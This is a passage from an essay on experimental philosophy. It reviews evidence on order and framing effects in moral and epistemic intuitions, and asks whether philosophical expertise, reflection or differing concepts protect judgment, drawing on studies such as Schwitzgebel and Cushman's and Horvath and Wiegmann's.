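Wiegmann and Waldmann offer a more detailed theory based on the causal structure of the cases. Flipping the switch has two separate results, saving the people on the main track and killing the person on the side track. People can focus on either result and ignore the other, and most who see this case first seem to focus on the saving. The push starts a single causal chain, in which the large person dies and the body then stops the train. People can think about the killing without thinking about the saving, but they can't think about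 the saving without thinking about the killing.

According to the theory, whatever stands out to people in one case also stands out in the next, if the structure of the next case allows it. People who consider the push first focus on the killing, so they then notice that flipping the switch also kills someone. If they consider the switch first, they focus on the saving, but they cannot then see the push simply as an act of saving, because the death comes before the rescue. On this account, the switch case is like an ambiguous picture, which looks different depending on what a person has just seen.

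They tested this theory in several ways:

- They invented a case in which someone pushes three people off the track and so saves them, but the train then runs on and kills another person. Here the saving comes first. Reading this case raised the rating for the switch from 4.28 to 4.69, though the difference was significant only by a lenient test.
- They paired this new case with the ordinary push. Participants approved of one and disapproved of the other, but neither case affected the other in either order. This is what the theory predicts, because in each case people can only carry over the part that comes first in its own chain.
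- They used stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous gas. Judging a case with a single chain first lowered the average rating for cases with two separate results from 3.87 to 3.33, and this happened even when the two cases were about different dangers.
- They raised the number of people saved to 1,000. This brought the push close to the middle of the scale and moved the switch towards the top. If people simply change their minds about whichever case they feel less sure of, the asymmetry should have reversed, but it did not.

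These are good tests, especially the one with two kinds of push, but the theory does not explain every effect. Sometimes each of two cases changes judgments of the other, and *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* calls these symmetric effects a puzzle.

A result of Andow's is also hard to square with a simple shift of attention from saving to killing. He asked people whether the fact that flipping the switch would save five lives was at least one moral reason in favour of doing it. 93% agreed when the switch case came first, but only 75% agreed after they had read about the push. A shift of attention would explain that. But the share who agreed that the bystander's death was a reason *against* flipping the switch also fell, from 90% to 78%, when it should have risen. (An earlier version of the experiment, with smaller groups, found no significant effect of order on either question.)

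If something like the causal theory is right, the order effect comes from poor conditions for judging, not from a misunderstanding of what "wrong" means. Flipping the switch both saves people and kills someone, and a person who was thinking well would take both into account whichever case came first. This diagnosis helps a defender of Bealer, but it also means that many people do not meet the required conditions when they judge one of the simplest cases in moral philosophy.

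### The disease problem

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published what became the standard example of a framing effect. Participants imagine that a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts, and choose between two programs. Half of them read one description of the programs and half read the other:

| Wording | Sure program | Risky program |
|---|---|---|
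| Saving | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be saved |
| Dying | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will die |

The two rows describe the same programs. If 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die. Both programs also save 200 people on average, because the risky one has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600. Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to prefer the sure program when they read about saving and the risky one when they read about dying. When Andow repeated the experiment with 98 people in Britain, 66% chose the sure program when the wording was about saving, compared with about 20% when it was about dying.

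At least 46% of people would therefore have chosen differently if they had read the other description. By Demaree-Cotton's method, about 54% of these choices were stable, well below her average of 80% for moral judgments.

Choosing either program is less obviously a mistake. Both save 200 people on average, so someone might reasonably think that neither is better and pick one on a whim. The error is thinking that the sure program is better when the description mentions saving and worse when it mentions dying. If one program really is better, average accuracy across the two groups was at most 57%.

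The usual explanation is that people avoid risks when they think about gains and take risks when they think about losses. Andow also asked participants what counted for and against each program. Of those who read the dying wording, 92% agreed that 400 people dying counted against the sure program, but only 74% of those who read the saving wording agreed that 400 people "not being saved" counted against it. The wording made no significant difference to what they thought counted for or against the risky program. People may therefore have changed their choice because deaths seem worse than failures to save, not because they felt differently about risk. Andow says this explanation would need more research.

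### Saving, killing and "you"

Wording also matters in the trolley cases. In 1996, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill described flipping the switch either as saving the five or as causing the death of the one. People agreed with it more readily when the wording mentioned saving. They already knew both outcomes from the story, so the wording only reminded them of one or the other. The footbridge case seems to have a similar effect when it comes first.

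The actor-observer effect is a difference in people's judgments that depends on whether a story is about "you" or somebody else. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz found that people were less willing to call flipping the switch permissible when the story was about "you". Demaree-Cotton objects that the two versions may not be morally equivalent. In two experiments with about 200 people each, Andow found no similar effect on what people count as a moral reason. People may therefore agree about which facts matter, whoever is acting, and still set a different standard for themselves.

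### When the wording carries information

Responding to a change of wording can be reasonable, because speakers have reasons for choosing their words. In *Even simple framing effects are rational*, Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes (2022) argue that basic, rational principles for understanding what other people say best explain many framing effects. They cite work on "information leakage" by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, who noticed that two descriptions can be true of the same facts and still give a listener different information. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full at first, so someone who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that somebody has been drinking from it.

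This could also explain some of the answers to the disease problem. An official who says that a program will save 200 people seems to be recommending it, while one who says that 400 people will die seems to be warning against it. Listeners might also take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. The sure program would then be better under the first wording than under the second, and choosing it would make sense only under the first.

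But this defence works only for people who draw such inferences, and so are in effect answering different questions. It does not help someone who realizes that the two descriptions are equivalent and still finds the sure program better only under one of them.

The argument also creates a problem for the case method. Philosophers choose their words too, and usually have a theory to support. If a philosopher describes the switch case as a chance to save five people, an attentive reader can tell which verdict the philosopher expects. The reader may be rational to follow this cue, but their agreement is then weaker evidence for the theory, because it partly reflects the philosopher's opinion.

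### Why priming findings collapsed and framing findings held

Psychologists used to see framing effects as one of many small influences on people's judgments. Much of the evidence for the others came from social priming, in which an experience unrelated to the question supposedly changes the answer. In a well-known 2008 experiment, described in FORRT's *Hot Coffee Effect*, Lawrence Williams and John Bargh had students hold a cup of hot or iced coffee. They predicted that physical warmth would bring ideas of personal warmth to mind, and so affect how the students saw other people. *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth* reports a later attempt to replicate the effect, which failed. Many other priming results have also failed to replicate, including claims that a dirty desk changes people's moral judgments.

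The main reason is statistical. Replication Index's *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods* points out that social psychology journals report an implausibly high rate of successful results, given the typical power of the studies. Power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect, so if studies have a power of 50%, only about half of them should succeed, even if every hypothesis they test is true. When nearly all published studies succeed, researchers must be leaving out failures or trying different analyses until one works. Many published effects will then be exaggerated or not real. This may also have happened with the Truetemp case, which Ziółkowski describes as a typical example of priming.

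Framing effects passed the same test. The effect in the disease problem is so large that Andow could easily detect it with 98 people. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, cites growing evidence that such effects occur in many cultures.

Priming and framing studies also differ in what they change. In a priming study, everyone answers the same question, and the researcher changes something irrelevant in the surroundings, like the temperature of a drink. In a framing study, the researcher changes the description people are thinking about, so an effect is much less surprising. The trolley order effect falls somewhere in between, since the question stays the same but the earlier case is relevant to it, unlike the drink's temperature.

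Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, concludes that framing effects need a new interpretation and suggests that they do not involve unstable intuitions. When he thinks about the disease problem, he has three intuitions at once: that the sure program is right under the saving wording, that the risky program is right under the dying wording, and that the right answer cannot depend on the wording. At least one of these must be false, but all three remain when he notices this. Like Bealer, he compares this to a visual illusion.

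### Two intuitions in one person

Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, applies a similar idea to single cases. Knobe thinks that, for many classic philosophical questions, most people have two conflicting intuitions, one favoring yes and the other favoring no. So even if half the participants in a study say yes and half say no, most of them may have both intuitions. They pick one answer because the form requires it, and what makes them pick it may be quite separate from what gave them the intuitions. This suggests how framing effects could work, though the paper is not about them. A change of wording could affect which intuition people report without changing the intuitions they have.

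Part of Knobe's case is theoretical. Psychologists often explain divided answers by saying that two mental processes lead to opposite judgments. In the footbridge case, one process might produce the intuition that the push is right, based on its consequences, while another produces the intuition that it is wrong, based on the act of pushing someone. If both processes normally run to the end, a person should have both intuitions. One process could instead shut the other down, but Knobe argues that this would be implausible on the theories psychologists actually hold.

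Knobe's main example concerns an act that breaks the text of a rule without defeating its purpose. A town where loud parties keep people awake forbids anyone to make music at home after midnight if they live within 50 feet of someone else. Late one night, a woman comes home and sings to herself almost inaudibly. Knobe reports that he immediately felt both that she had violated the rule and that she had not.

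Brian Flanagan and colleagues gave each participant four cases about rules. In two of them, someone broke a rule's text without defeating its purpose, as the singer did. In the other two, someone defeated the purpose without breaking the text. The great majority of participants followed the text in some cases and the purpose in others. If some people cared only about text and others only about purpose, most participants would have followed one standard in all four cases.

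This does not show that anyone had both intuitions about the *same* case. As Knobe acknowledges, each person might have, say, a 65% chance of a text-based intuition about any given case and a 35% chance of a purpose-based one, but never both. He therefore adds an experiment in which Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues told participants that they could win money by giving the same answer as another participant. This made people more likely to follow the text. The prize gave them no new reason to think that the text was what mattered, so it probably changed their answers without changing their intuitions.

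More direct evidence comes from studies that let people give both answers. One used the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle in which an owner gradually replaces every plank of a ship and then builds a second ship from the old planks. When researchers made people in 22 countries choose which ship was the original, most samples were divided. But when Vilius Dranseika let participants say that it made sense to call either ship the original, most did. One wrote, "I completely get both sides".

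In another study, Oisín Deery and colleagues asked people separately about two opposing views of free will. One view holds that deciding on the basis of your own values is enough to make you the ultimate source of your decisions, while the other holds that you must also have had the final say about what your values were. Most participants agreed with both. This result is less convincing because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a researcher gives them. People who agreed more with one view also tended to agree more with the other, as we would expect if some participants were simply inclined to agree.

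Knobe calls the evidence for his hypothesis "moderate", as well as limited and unsystematic. None of these studies was designed to test it. He also restricts the hypothesis to questions philosophers have long debated, so he does not expect people to feel torn about whether it is wrong to torture innocent children. Even for debated questions, he thinks some disagreements are real differences in intuition. For example, people with less education are more likely to say that if two people swapped brains, each person's obligations would stay with the body. They may lack the knowledge about brains that prompts the opposite intuition.

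The hypothesis also does not by itself explain why the trolley order effect runs in only one direction. If people have intuitions both for and against the push, judging the switch case first should sometimes lead them to report the one in favour. Perhaps the intuition against the push is much stronger. Or perhaps, as Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory suggests, people find it hard to think about the saving without first thinking about the killing.

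### Stable intuitions can still be false

If Knobe is right, a shift in people's answers does not show that their intuitions have shifted. This would protect Bealer's claim that intuitions resist influence better than beliefs do, because a new wording could change people's conclusions without changing either of their conflicting intuitions. It would also make survey percentages less important. Suppose a philosopher feels pulled both ways about a case, settles on one answer after years of thought, and then learns that most people chose the other. Knobe points out that these people may have started from the same intuitions and reflected on them for only a few seconds.

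But this stability does not make the intuitions reliable. If everyone has both an intuition that the singer violated the rule and an intuition that she did not, and the two contradict each other, exactly half of those intuitions are false, even if 90% of people give the same answer on the form. When people give different answers, many of them may still have only true intuitions about the case, but on Knobe's hypothesis everyone who feels the conflict has a false one.

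Sometimes the contradiction may only be apparent. Participants in another study tended to agree both that someone like the singer had violated the rule "in a narrow sense" and that she had not *truly* violated it. Knobe thinks both answers may be correct for some philosophical questions. That is harder to believe about the disease problem, because there would have to be a sense in which the sure program is better when an official says that 200 people will be saved and worse when the same official says that 400 will die.

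Bealer's theory allows for some false intuitions, and a person who has conflicting intuitions about a case at least has a warning that something is wrong. Weinberg says philosophers usually lack such a warning, and many people never get one. Someone who reads only the version of the disease problem that describes lives saved may feel no conflict, and would have to rewrite the problem in terms of deaths to discover one.

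## Whether philosophical training or reflection protects judgment

Philosophers learn to vary the details and wording of a case, so they might notice conflicts between their intuitions that other people miss. According to the expertise defense, this means that findings about untrained people do not apply to trained philosophers. Experiments on philosophers give this defense little support, at least for moral judgments. According to the related reflection defense, the variation in intuitions would disappear if people thought carefully before answering, but this defense has little more support.

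### The analogy with other experts

Kirk Ludwig compares philosophers with mathematicians. Untrained people have unreliable intuitions about the sizes of infinite collections, but nobody distrusts mathematicians for that reason. Regina Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, notes that proponents of this defence often make the same comparison with physicists. If most people misjudged where a ball would land after rolling off a table, physicists would not revise their theories of motion. Steven Hales, whom Buckwalter quotes, claims that professional philosophers' intuitions are "much more reliable than either those of inexperienced students or the 'folk'".

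Ludwig and Timothy Williamson also point to skills that training might improve, such as noticing which details of a case matter. Ludwig holds that a person doing a thought experiment must be able to tell which of their judgments rest solely on competence with a concept. Someone who thinks farmers rarely keep sheep beside a road might for that reason deny that the driver among the poodles knows there is a sheep in the pasture. That judgment rests partly on a belief about farms, and a trained philosopher should be less likely to mistake it for one that rests solely on competence with the concept of knowledge.

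Williamson argues that the critics bear the burden of proof. They want philosophers to give up an important part of their practice, so they need evidence about philosophers. Jonathan Weinberg, Chad Gonnerman, Cameron Buckner and Joshua Alexander replied in 2010 that the defenders bear it, because there are good reasons to doubt that philosophical training produces the right kind of expertise. Rini observes in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that both sides agree the matter is ultimately empirical. Who bears the burden matters most when there is no evidence about philosophers, and there is now a fair amount.

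### Expertise and feedback

Weinberg and his colleagues drew on research into how people become experts. Expertise usually requires clear feedback, and philosophers seldom get any on their case judgments. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether the prediction was right, whereas a philosopher who judges that the driver lacks knowledge may find out that colleagues agree, but no later event will show whether they are all correct. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, likewise argue that people are unlikely to develop a high standard of moral expertise without accurate feedback.

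Horvath uses chess as an example of real mastery. Serious players judge thousands of positions over many years, and stronger players or computers promptly correct them. A typical international master would beat an average club player in about 97% of games and lose fewer than 1%. Williamson thinks philosophical training has some of the same features, and teachers do correct students who misread a case. But if a teacher also corrects the student's verdict about the case, the student may learn only to agree with the teacher.

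Horvath distinguishes two versions of the expertise defense. Philosophers might be masters, whose judgments are far better than other people's across their whole field. Or they might merely be immune to distortion, meaning that they have roughly the same intuitions as everyone else but are less influenced by factors like the order of the cases.

The evidence for mastery is weak. In a 2012 study by Edouard Machery, 84% of philosophers of language and 77% of lay people gave Kripke's answer to a version of the Gödel case, which was not a significant difference. Samuel Schindler and Pierre Saint-Germier compared philosophers with lay people on six thought experiments and found significant differences in only three. Horvath takes the lack of dramatic differences to count against mastery. This inference is weaker when the cases are easy, because even a chess grandmaster and a beginner will agree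 that giving away a queen for nothing is a bad idea. If the textbook cases are easy, as Bealer thinks many of them are, ordinary people should mostly agree with philosophers.

A better reason for doubt is that specialists disagree with each other. Horvath and Alex Wiegmann gave epistemologists, who study knowledge, cases like that of a person who sees a real barn in an area full of fake ones. The epistemologists were fairly polarized over whether the person knows that it is a barn. On average they leaned towards saying that the person does know, although some textbooks treat the opposite answer as settled.

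The claim that philosophers are immune to the effects of order and wording is more modest and easier to test, since researchers can measure whether changing either one affects philosophers less than it affects other people.

### Order effects on philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, built on their 2012 study, in which philosophers and others judged trolley cases, cases about doing harm versus allowing it, and cases of moral luck. (In a typical case of moral luck, two people drive drunk, but only one happens to kill somebody.) Taking all three kinds together, the researchers found no evidence that the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments less than other people's.

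The order also seemed to influence the philosophers' general principles. Of the philosophers who judged the switch case before the footbridge case, 62% later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Only 46% of those who judged the cases in the other order did so. The order of these cases had no such effect on non-philosophers. Rini reports that the gap was wider when the researchers also reversed the order of the moral luck cases, which are unrelated to the doctrine. About two thirds of philosophers endorsed the doctrine in one arrangement and less than a third in the other.

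Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that philosophers were using their training to rationalize. If so, the philosophers saw how the principle related to the cases and made the two consistent, but did not notice that the order of the cases had influenced their verdicts.

The 2015 study tested philosophers under several conditions that might have improved their judgments. Its participants included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case and one other trolley case, in random order. The other was either a version of the footbridge case (the "push") or one in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim (the "drop"). Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

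For the two groups combined, the average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second. That is a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium-sized. As in earlier studies of untrained people, ratings of the other cases changed less, by 0.18 standard deviations for the push and 0.31 for the drop.

The researchers also counted how many people gave both cases the same rating. This is a useful measure because much of the debate about trolley cases is over whether there is a moral difference between them. Participants were more likely to rate the cases the same if the switch came second:

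| Group | Pair of cases | Same rating, switch first | Same rating, switch second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | Push and switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants | Drop and switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics | Either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | Either pair | 42% | 52% |

The study had a 95% chance of detecting even a fairly small difference between philosophers and other academics in the size of the order effect, but it found no significant one. The effect was slightly smaller among philosophers on the measure in the table. But the shift was 30 percentage points among ethics specialists, compared with 10 among other philosophers. Only 99 specialists entered this comparison and the difference was not quite significant, so it would be rash to conclude that specializing in ethics makes people more suggestible. Still, these figures show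 little sign that specialists are immune to the order effect. If there is a fact about whether the two cases differ morally, the specialists' average accuracy was at most about 59%.

### Framing effects on philosophers

The same participants then answered two questions like the disease problem. In one, a disease threatened 800 people, and in the other, a nuclear meltdown threatened 600. One question described the outcomes in terms of people saved and the other in terms of people dying. The shares who chose the risky program in the first question they saw were:

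| Group | Wording about dying | Wording about saving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

At least 47% of philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other wording first. The effect of wording was slightly larger for philosophers than for non-philosophers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If one of the programs is better, philosophers' average accuracy was at most about 56%.

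These results fit poorly with the earlier defence of such choices, that "200 people will be saved" may suggest *at least* 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that if people were responding to what the words suggest, the wording should have influenced their second answers in the same way as their first. Instead, people's second answers moved towards what others had chosen under the opposite wording, as if they were sticking to their first choice. Experts on framing would presumably also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

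### Delay, familiarity and stable opinions

The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides of each case and how they would respond if somebody described it differently. They also made these participants wait 15 seconds before answering. This group took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for everyone else.

Reflection changed some answers. Of the participants who had to reflect, 39% gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases influenced both groups about equally, and telling participants to consider other descriptions did not detectably weaken the framing effect.

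At the end of the questionnaire, 77% of the philosophers said they were familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had had a stable opinion about them before the study, and 20% considered themselves experts on them. For framing effects, the figures were 62%, 26% and 13%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the order or framing effects were smaller in any of these groups. They had less statistical power here, so they could have missed a modest benefit, but the trends were mostly toward larger effects. They admitted that they were surprised, and still doubted that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem, would change her view depending on the order of the cases.

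Unlike in their earlier work, the order of the trolley cases did not affect how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59% in one order and 62% in the other). But the choice of cases did affect their views on another principle. Of the philosophers who had read about the drop, 32% said that harming one person face to face to help several is morally *better* than doing it less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. So there is some evidence that the cases philosophers happen to consider affect the principles they accept, but it is much less consistent than the evidence about their judgments of the cases themselves.

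### Five framing effects

The studies by Schwitzgebel and Cushman covered only a few effects. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five well-known ones on moral philosophers and lay people, using a moral story for each:

- Focus: a man can divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. One wording says that he should do this, "which will result in" the five being saved, and the other mentions the fisherman being killed.
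- Prospect: this is a version of the disease problem.
- Accounting: people often assign gains and losses to separate mental accounts, so the way a description groups them can affect a decision.
- Perspective: the story is about "you" or about somebody else.
- Decoy: an extra option that few people would choose makes one of the other options look better.

The table gives the results for each effect. "Weak evidence" means the result was significant only by a lenient test, which counts only changes in the expected direction.

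| Effect | Moral philosophers | Lay people | Significant difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | No significant effect | Clear effect | Yes, philosophers less affected |
| Prospect | Clear effect | Clear effect | Yes, philosophers less affected |
| Accounting | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | No |
| Perspective | No significant effect | No significant effect | No |
| Decoy | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | No |

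In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, an earlier version of the paper, Wiegmann and Horvath (2020) call these results relatively good news for the expertise defense, since previous studies had found no advantage. The advantage is not very secure. Averaged over the five stories, the difference between the groups was not significant. In an online discussion of the study, one of the researchers also acknowledged that the difference for Focus would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, although the difference for Prospect would.

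It is unclear why philosophers had an advantage on the disease problem here but not in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study. It may be because Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other academics, most of whom had doctorates. If advanced education of any kind helps a little, philosophers would have a larger advantage over the general public than over chemists or historians, and that advantage would have little to do with philosophy.

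Philosophers may also have done better on Focus because they read the case more accurately. A reader of the online article suggested that mentioning the fisherman's death could make people think the man intends to kill the fisherman. Horvath and Wiegmann replied that nothing in the story suggests this, so lay people who assumed it would have misunderstood the case, and philosophers would still have done better. Ludwig had this kind of skill in mind. But even if philosophers have it, Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody could have predicted without experiments that philosophers would resist this effect but succumb to the one in the disease problem.

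### Other effects on philosophers

The Perspective result casts doubt on an earlier finding by Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich. In 2013 they gave philosophers at a conference the switch case and a story by Bernard Williams in which soldiers will free a group of captives if a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. In one case, 36% of philosophers approved of the act when the story was about "you" and 9% when it was about somebody else. In the other, the figures were 89% and 64%. Untrained people had shown an effect of similar size in the opposite direction, and the researchers concluded that philosophers were just as biased. Nobody had a convincing explanation for the reversal, and since Horvath and Wiegmann found no effect in either group with a larger sample, the original finding may well have been a false positive. A companion finding, that the smell of a disinfectant changes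 philosophers' moral judgments, is one of a group of priming effects that have mostly failed to replicate.

Some other findings are harder to dismiss. Guido Löhr asked philosophers about several versions of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would simulate any pleasant life a person chose. Philosophers were somewhat more consistent than lay people, but 29% of them still gave inconsistent answers. Because the same people judged several versions, this figure doesn't depend on comparing different groups.

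Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer gave ethicists and lay people a trolley case with two options, pushing a person onto the track or doing nothing, and a version with four more options. Ethicists' views of the original two options changed significantly depending on which version they saw first, but lay people's did not. One speculative explanation is that the additional options prompted the ethicists to look for a principle covering all of them, as the 2012 study suggests they do when they judge a series of cases.

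### Rini's objection

Rini argues that the experiments by Tobia's group and the 2012 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman do not properly test philosophical expertise. She points out that philosophers already know the trolley problem. Many have taught it, and some have published on it. When surveyed about it, they would naturally repeat views they formed long before. The order of the cases should then not affect their answers, even if their intuitions are as easy to distort as anyone's. The order did affect their answers, and this effect needs explaining.

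She considers four explanations of why some philosophers did not simply repeat a settled view:

1. They were not experts. Some may have exaggerated their qualifications online, or never have studied these cases.
2. They were not paying attention and answered without recognizing the case.
3. They had no settled view, and chose an answer because the survey required one.
4. They had formed views before, but these views were unstable and changed over time.

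Only the last explanation could threaten the expertise defense, and Rini thinks it would do so only if the philosophers did not know their views were unstable. She relies on John Rawls's 1951 idea of a considered judgment, which is one that is confident and stable. Philosophers are supposed to build their theories from considered judgments alone, so a philosopher who feels torn about the trolley problem, and says so, would not use a verdict on it as evidence. Jennifer Wright found that the order of the cases had less influence on untrained people's judgments when they were more confident about them. Perhaps the philosophers who switched would have admitted to being unsure.

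That criticism of the early studies was fair. In a survey of professional philosophers that allowed more nuanced answers, only about 48% simply accepted or rejected turning the trolley. The others chose answers such as "leaning toward" one option or "there is no fact of the matter".

The 2015 study answers much of this objection. The effect was no smaller among those who specialized in ethics or claimed expertise on these very cases, which is evidence that it did not come from non-experts. The reflection period did not reduce it, as it should have if the problem was inattention. Those who reported a stable opinion were no less affected, which is evidence that the effect did not come from people who knew they had no settled view. A defender can still say that people are poor at reporting whether their opinions are stable, especially just after answering questions about them. But Rini's argument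 needs philosophers to be good at recognizing which of their opinions are stable, since otherwise they could not tell which of their judgments to use.

She proposes questioning the same philosophers at two different times, asking how confident they are, and letting them answer that they have no settled view. This would provide much better evidence of individual instability than comparing groups does. It would also show whether confident judgments last, which matters more to philosophical practice than whether ethicists sometimes waver on a survey.

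### Skill in argument

Philosophers might handle their intuitions better than other people do, even if they have no special talent for intuition. Rini points out that most experiments test only whether philosophers have better intuitions, not whether they make better use of them, for example by discarding the weak ones. There is some evidence that philosophers reason unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers outperformed others on simple mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and another in which graduate students in philosophy were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments.

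Horvath goes further and, like Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen, thinks that philosophers mainly argue for their verdicts on cases. In Gettier's paper, for instance, a man has good but misleading evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Gettier says that the man lacks knowledge, and adds that the man's belief is true "by the sheerest coincidence". Horvath reads this as a short argument whose premise is a general claim about knowledge and luck. Experimenters have hardly tested judgments about such general claims, so on this view most of their findings are irrelevant.

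But if arguments justify these verdicts, they should be able to change people's minds. Tomasz Wysocki gave participants an argument either for or against attributing knowledge in a Gettier case about a stopped clock, and neither argument significantly affected their judgments. Perhaps people form a verdict first and then give the arguments little weight. However, the participants were not philosophers, and a single short argument in a survey offers much less instruction and discussion than a seminar.

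A more serious worry is that skill in argument can preserve an error. Suppose a philosopher considers the footbridge case first, judges both trolley cases to be equally wrong, and then argues carefully against the doctrine of double effect. The argument could be excellent even though its starting point depended on the order of the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman thought they saw this in 2012. The effect on the doctrine did not recur in 2015, but neither study found that philosophers were better at preventing it. The best protection is probably objections from other philosophers, who may have started from a different case.

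### Whether reflection helps untrained people

Reflection might protect judgment even without philosophical training. Antti Kauppinen argues that when philosophers say a case is intuitively not one of knowledge, they mean that competent users of the concept would say so after careful thought in suitable conditions. On this view, questionnaires don't test such claims, because they collect gut reactions rather than considered judgments.

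Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested whether reflection changes lay people's answers and brings them closer to philosophers'. They ran five experiments with over 1,800 participants, using four cases on which philosophers mostly agree:

- Wanda reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped days ago. Does she know what time it is?
- Kate, who has studied hard for an exam, goes blank and then hesitantly writes the correct year of Queen Elizabeth's death. Does she know the year, and does she believe it?
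- The head of a film studio adopts a profitable policy, not caring that it will make the films better or, in another version, worse. Did he know that it would?
- The Gödel case.

Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering. Others expected double pay for a correct answer, knew they would have to explain their answer, or first solved a mathematical puzzle meant to make them think analytically. The rest answered in the usual way.

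The answers hardly changed. In the first experiment with the stopped clock, offering money or asking for reasons seemed to bring people's answers slightly closer to those of philosophers. When Kneer and colleagues repeated these conditions with more people, offering money had a significant effect in the opposite direction, making participants more likely to say that Wanda knows the time. People who chose to take longer answered much like those who were quick, and a preference for analytical thinking made no consistent difference.

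This is good evidence that an extra minute of thought does not bring lay people's verdicts into line with philosophers', but weaker evidence about reliability. The experiments did not test whether reflection reduces order or framing effects, and they measured improvement against philosophers' answers, a standard that a critic of the case method would not accept. On order and framing effects, Kneer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who enjoy thinking, or do well on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were no less sensitive to such influences. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's delay tested this more directly, and it didn't help academics.

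Kneer and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed small effects, and that they tested reflection only in a thin sense, as attention and effort. Kauppinen thinks a researcher would also need to talk with participants, vary the examples and draw out what their answers imply. Ludwig wants judgments that rest only on conceptual competence. Kneer and colleagues reply that such demanding standards may exclude much of what philosophers do, and that it would be cheating to define reflection so that no experiment could find a flaw in it. This reply seems right against anyone who uses the reflection defense to protect philosophy as it is now, but it has less force against someone like Bealer, who makes a claim about what people could achieve in much better conditions.

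### What this means for full understanding

Bealer's theory does not predict that philosophers will have much better intuitions than other people, because an ordinary speaker may already possess the concept of wrongness determinately and gain nothing from philosophical training. But philosophers who have spent years studying the concept are probably the people least likely to misunderstand it or understand it incompletely. When philosophers' verdicts change with the order of the cases, a defender of the theory cannot easily attribute the change to a poor understanding of the concept.

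As with untrained people, a judgment that changes with the order of the cases suggests poor conditions for judging more than a simple misunderstanding of wrongness, which should produce the same mistake in either order. The change could also come from a gap in someone's understanding of wrongness, if that understanding doesn't settle the switch case and the earlier case sways their answer.

Poor conditions are harder to blame when the participants are philosophers. Many of the philosophers knew the problem well, and half of them were told to think about other ways of describing it. They may well have given it more attention than someone gives a new example in a journal. A defender following Bealer can reply that good conditions include long discussion with others. But philosophers have been discussing trolley cases since 1967, and the specialists who know that discussion best showed no sign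 of being less affected.

These results mostly concern ethics and cases on which many philosophers admit they are undecided. They do not show that philosophers waver about whether torture is wrong, or that epistemologists would change their minds about the driver if they read another story first. But for the disputed moral cases, training, claimed expertise and a stable opinion all failed to identify people whose judgments resist these influences. If we want to rely on someone's verdict about such a case because they understand the concept, we need some other way to tell whether they judged well.

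## Whether people who disagree are using different concepts

Unlike the expertise defense, the concept-divergence reply doesn't assume that some people judge cases better than others. If two groups mean different things by "knows", one can truly say that a man knows something and the other can truly say that he does not. Each group might fully understand its own concept and apply it correctly, as Bealer's theory would lead us to expect. This is a reasonable explanation of some cultural differences, but it does little to explain order and framing effects, and it has more serious drawbacks in ethics than in the theory of knowledge.

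### How both answers could be true

Ernest Sosa replied to the 2001 study by Weinberg, Nichols and Stich by asking why philosophers should not explain the disagreement as "merely verbal". Ichikawa quotes his suggestion at length in *Virtue, Intuition, and Philosophical Methodology* (2011). Sosa suggested that East Asian students may use "know" for a valuable status that a belief can have only if it meets some communal standard, while Western students may use it for a status with little or no communal element. An East Asian student who says that someone does not know would then mean that the person's belief lacks the communal status, and a Western student who says that the person does know would not be denying this.

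The difference between the groups in Sosa's example is the reverse of the one in the car case, where East Asian students were more willing than Western students to attribute knowledge. His example better fits the story of Charles and the falling rock, where East Asian students were less willing to say that Charles knows the temperature. But most Western students also denied that he knows it, so the Western students would themselves have to be divided between the two concepts.

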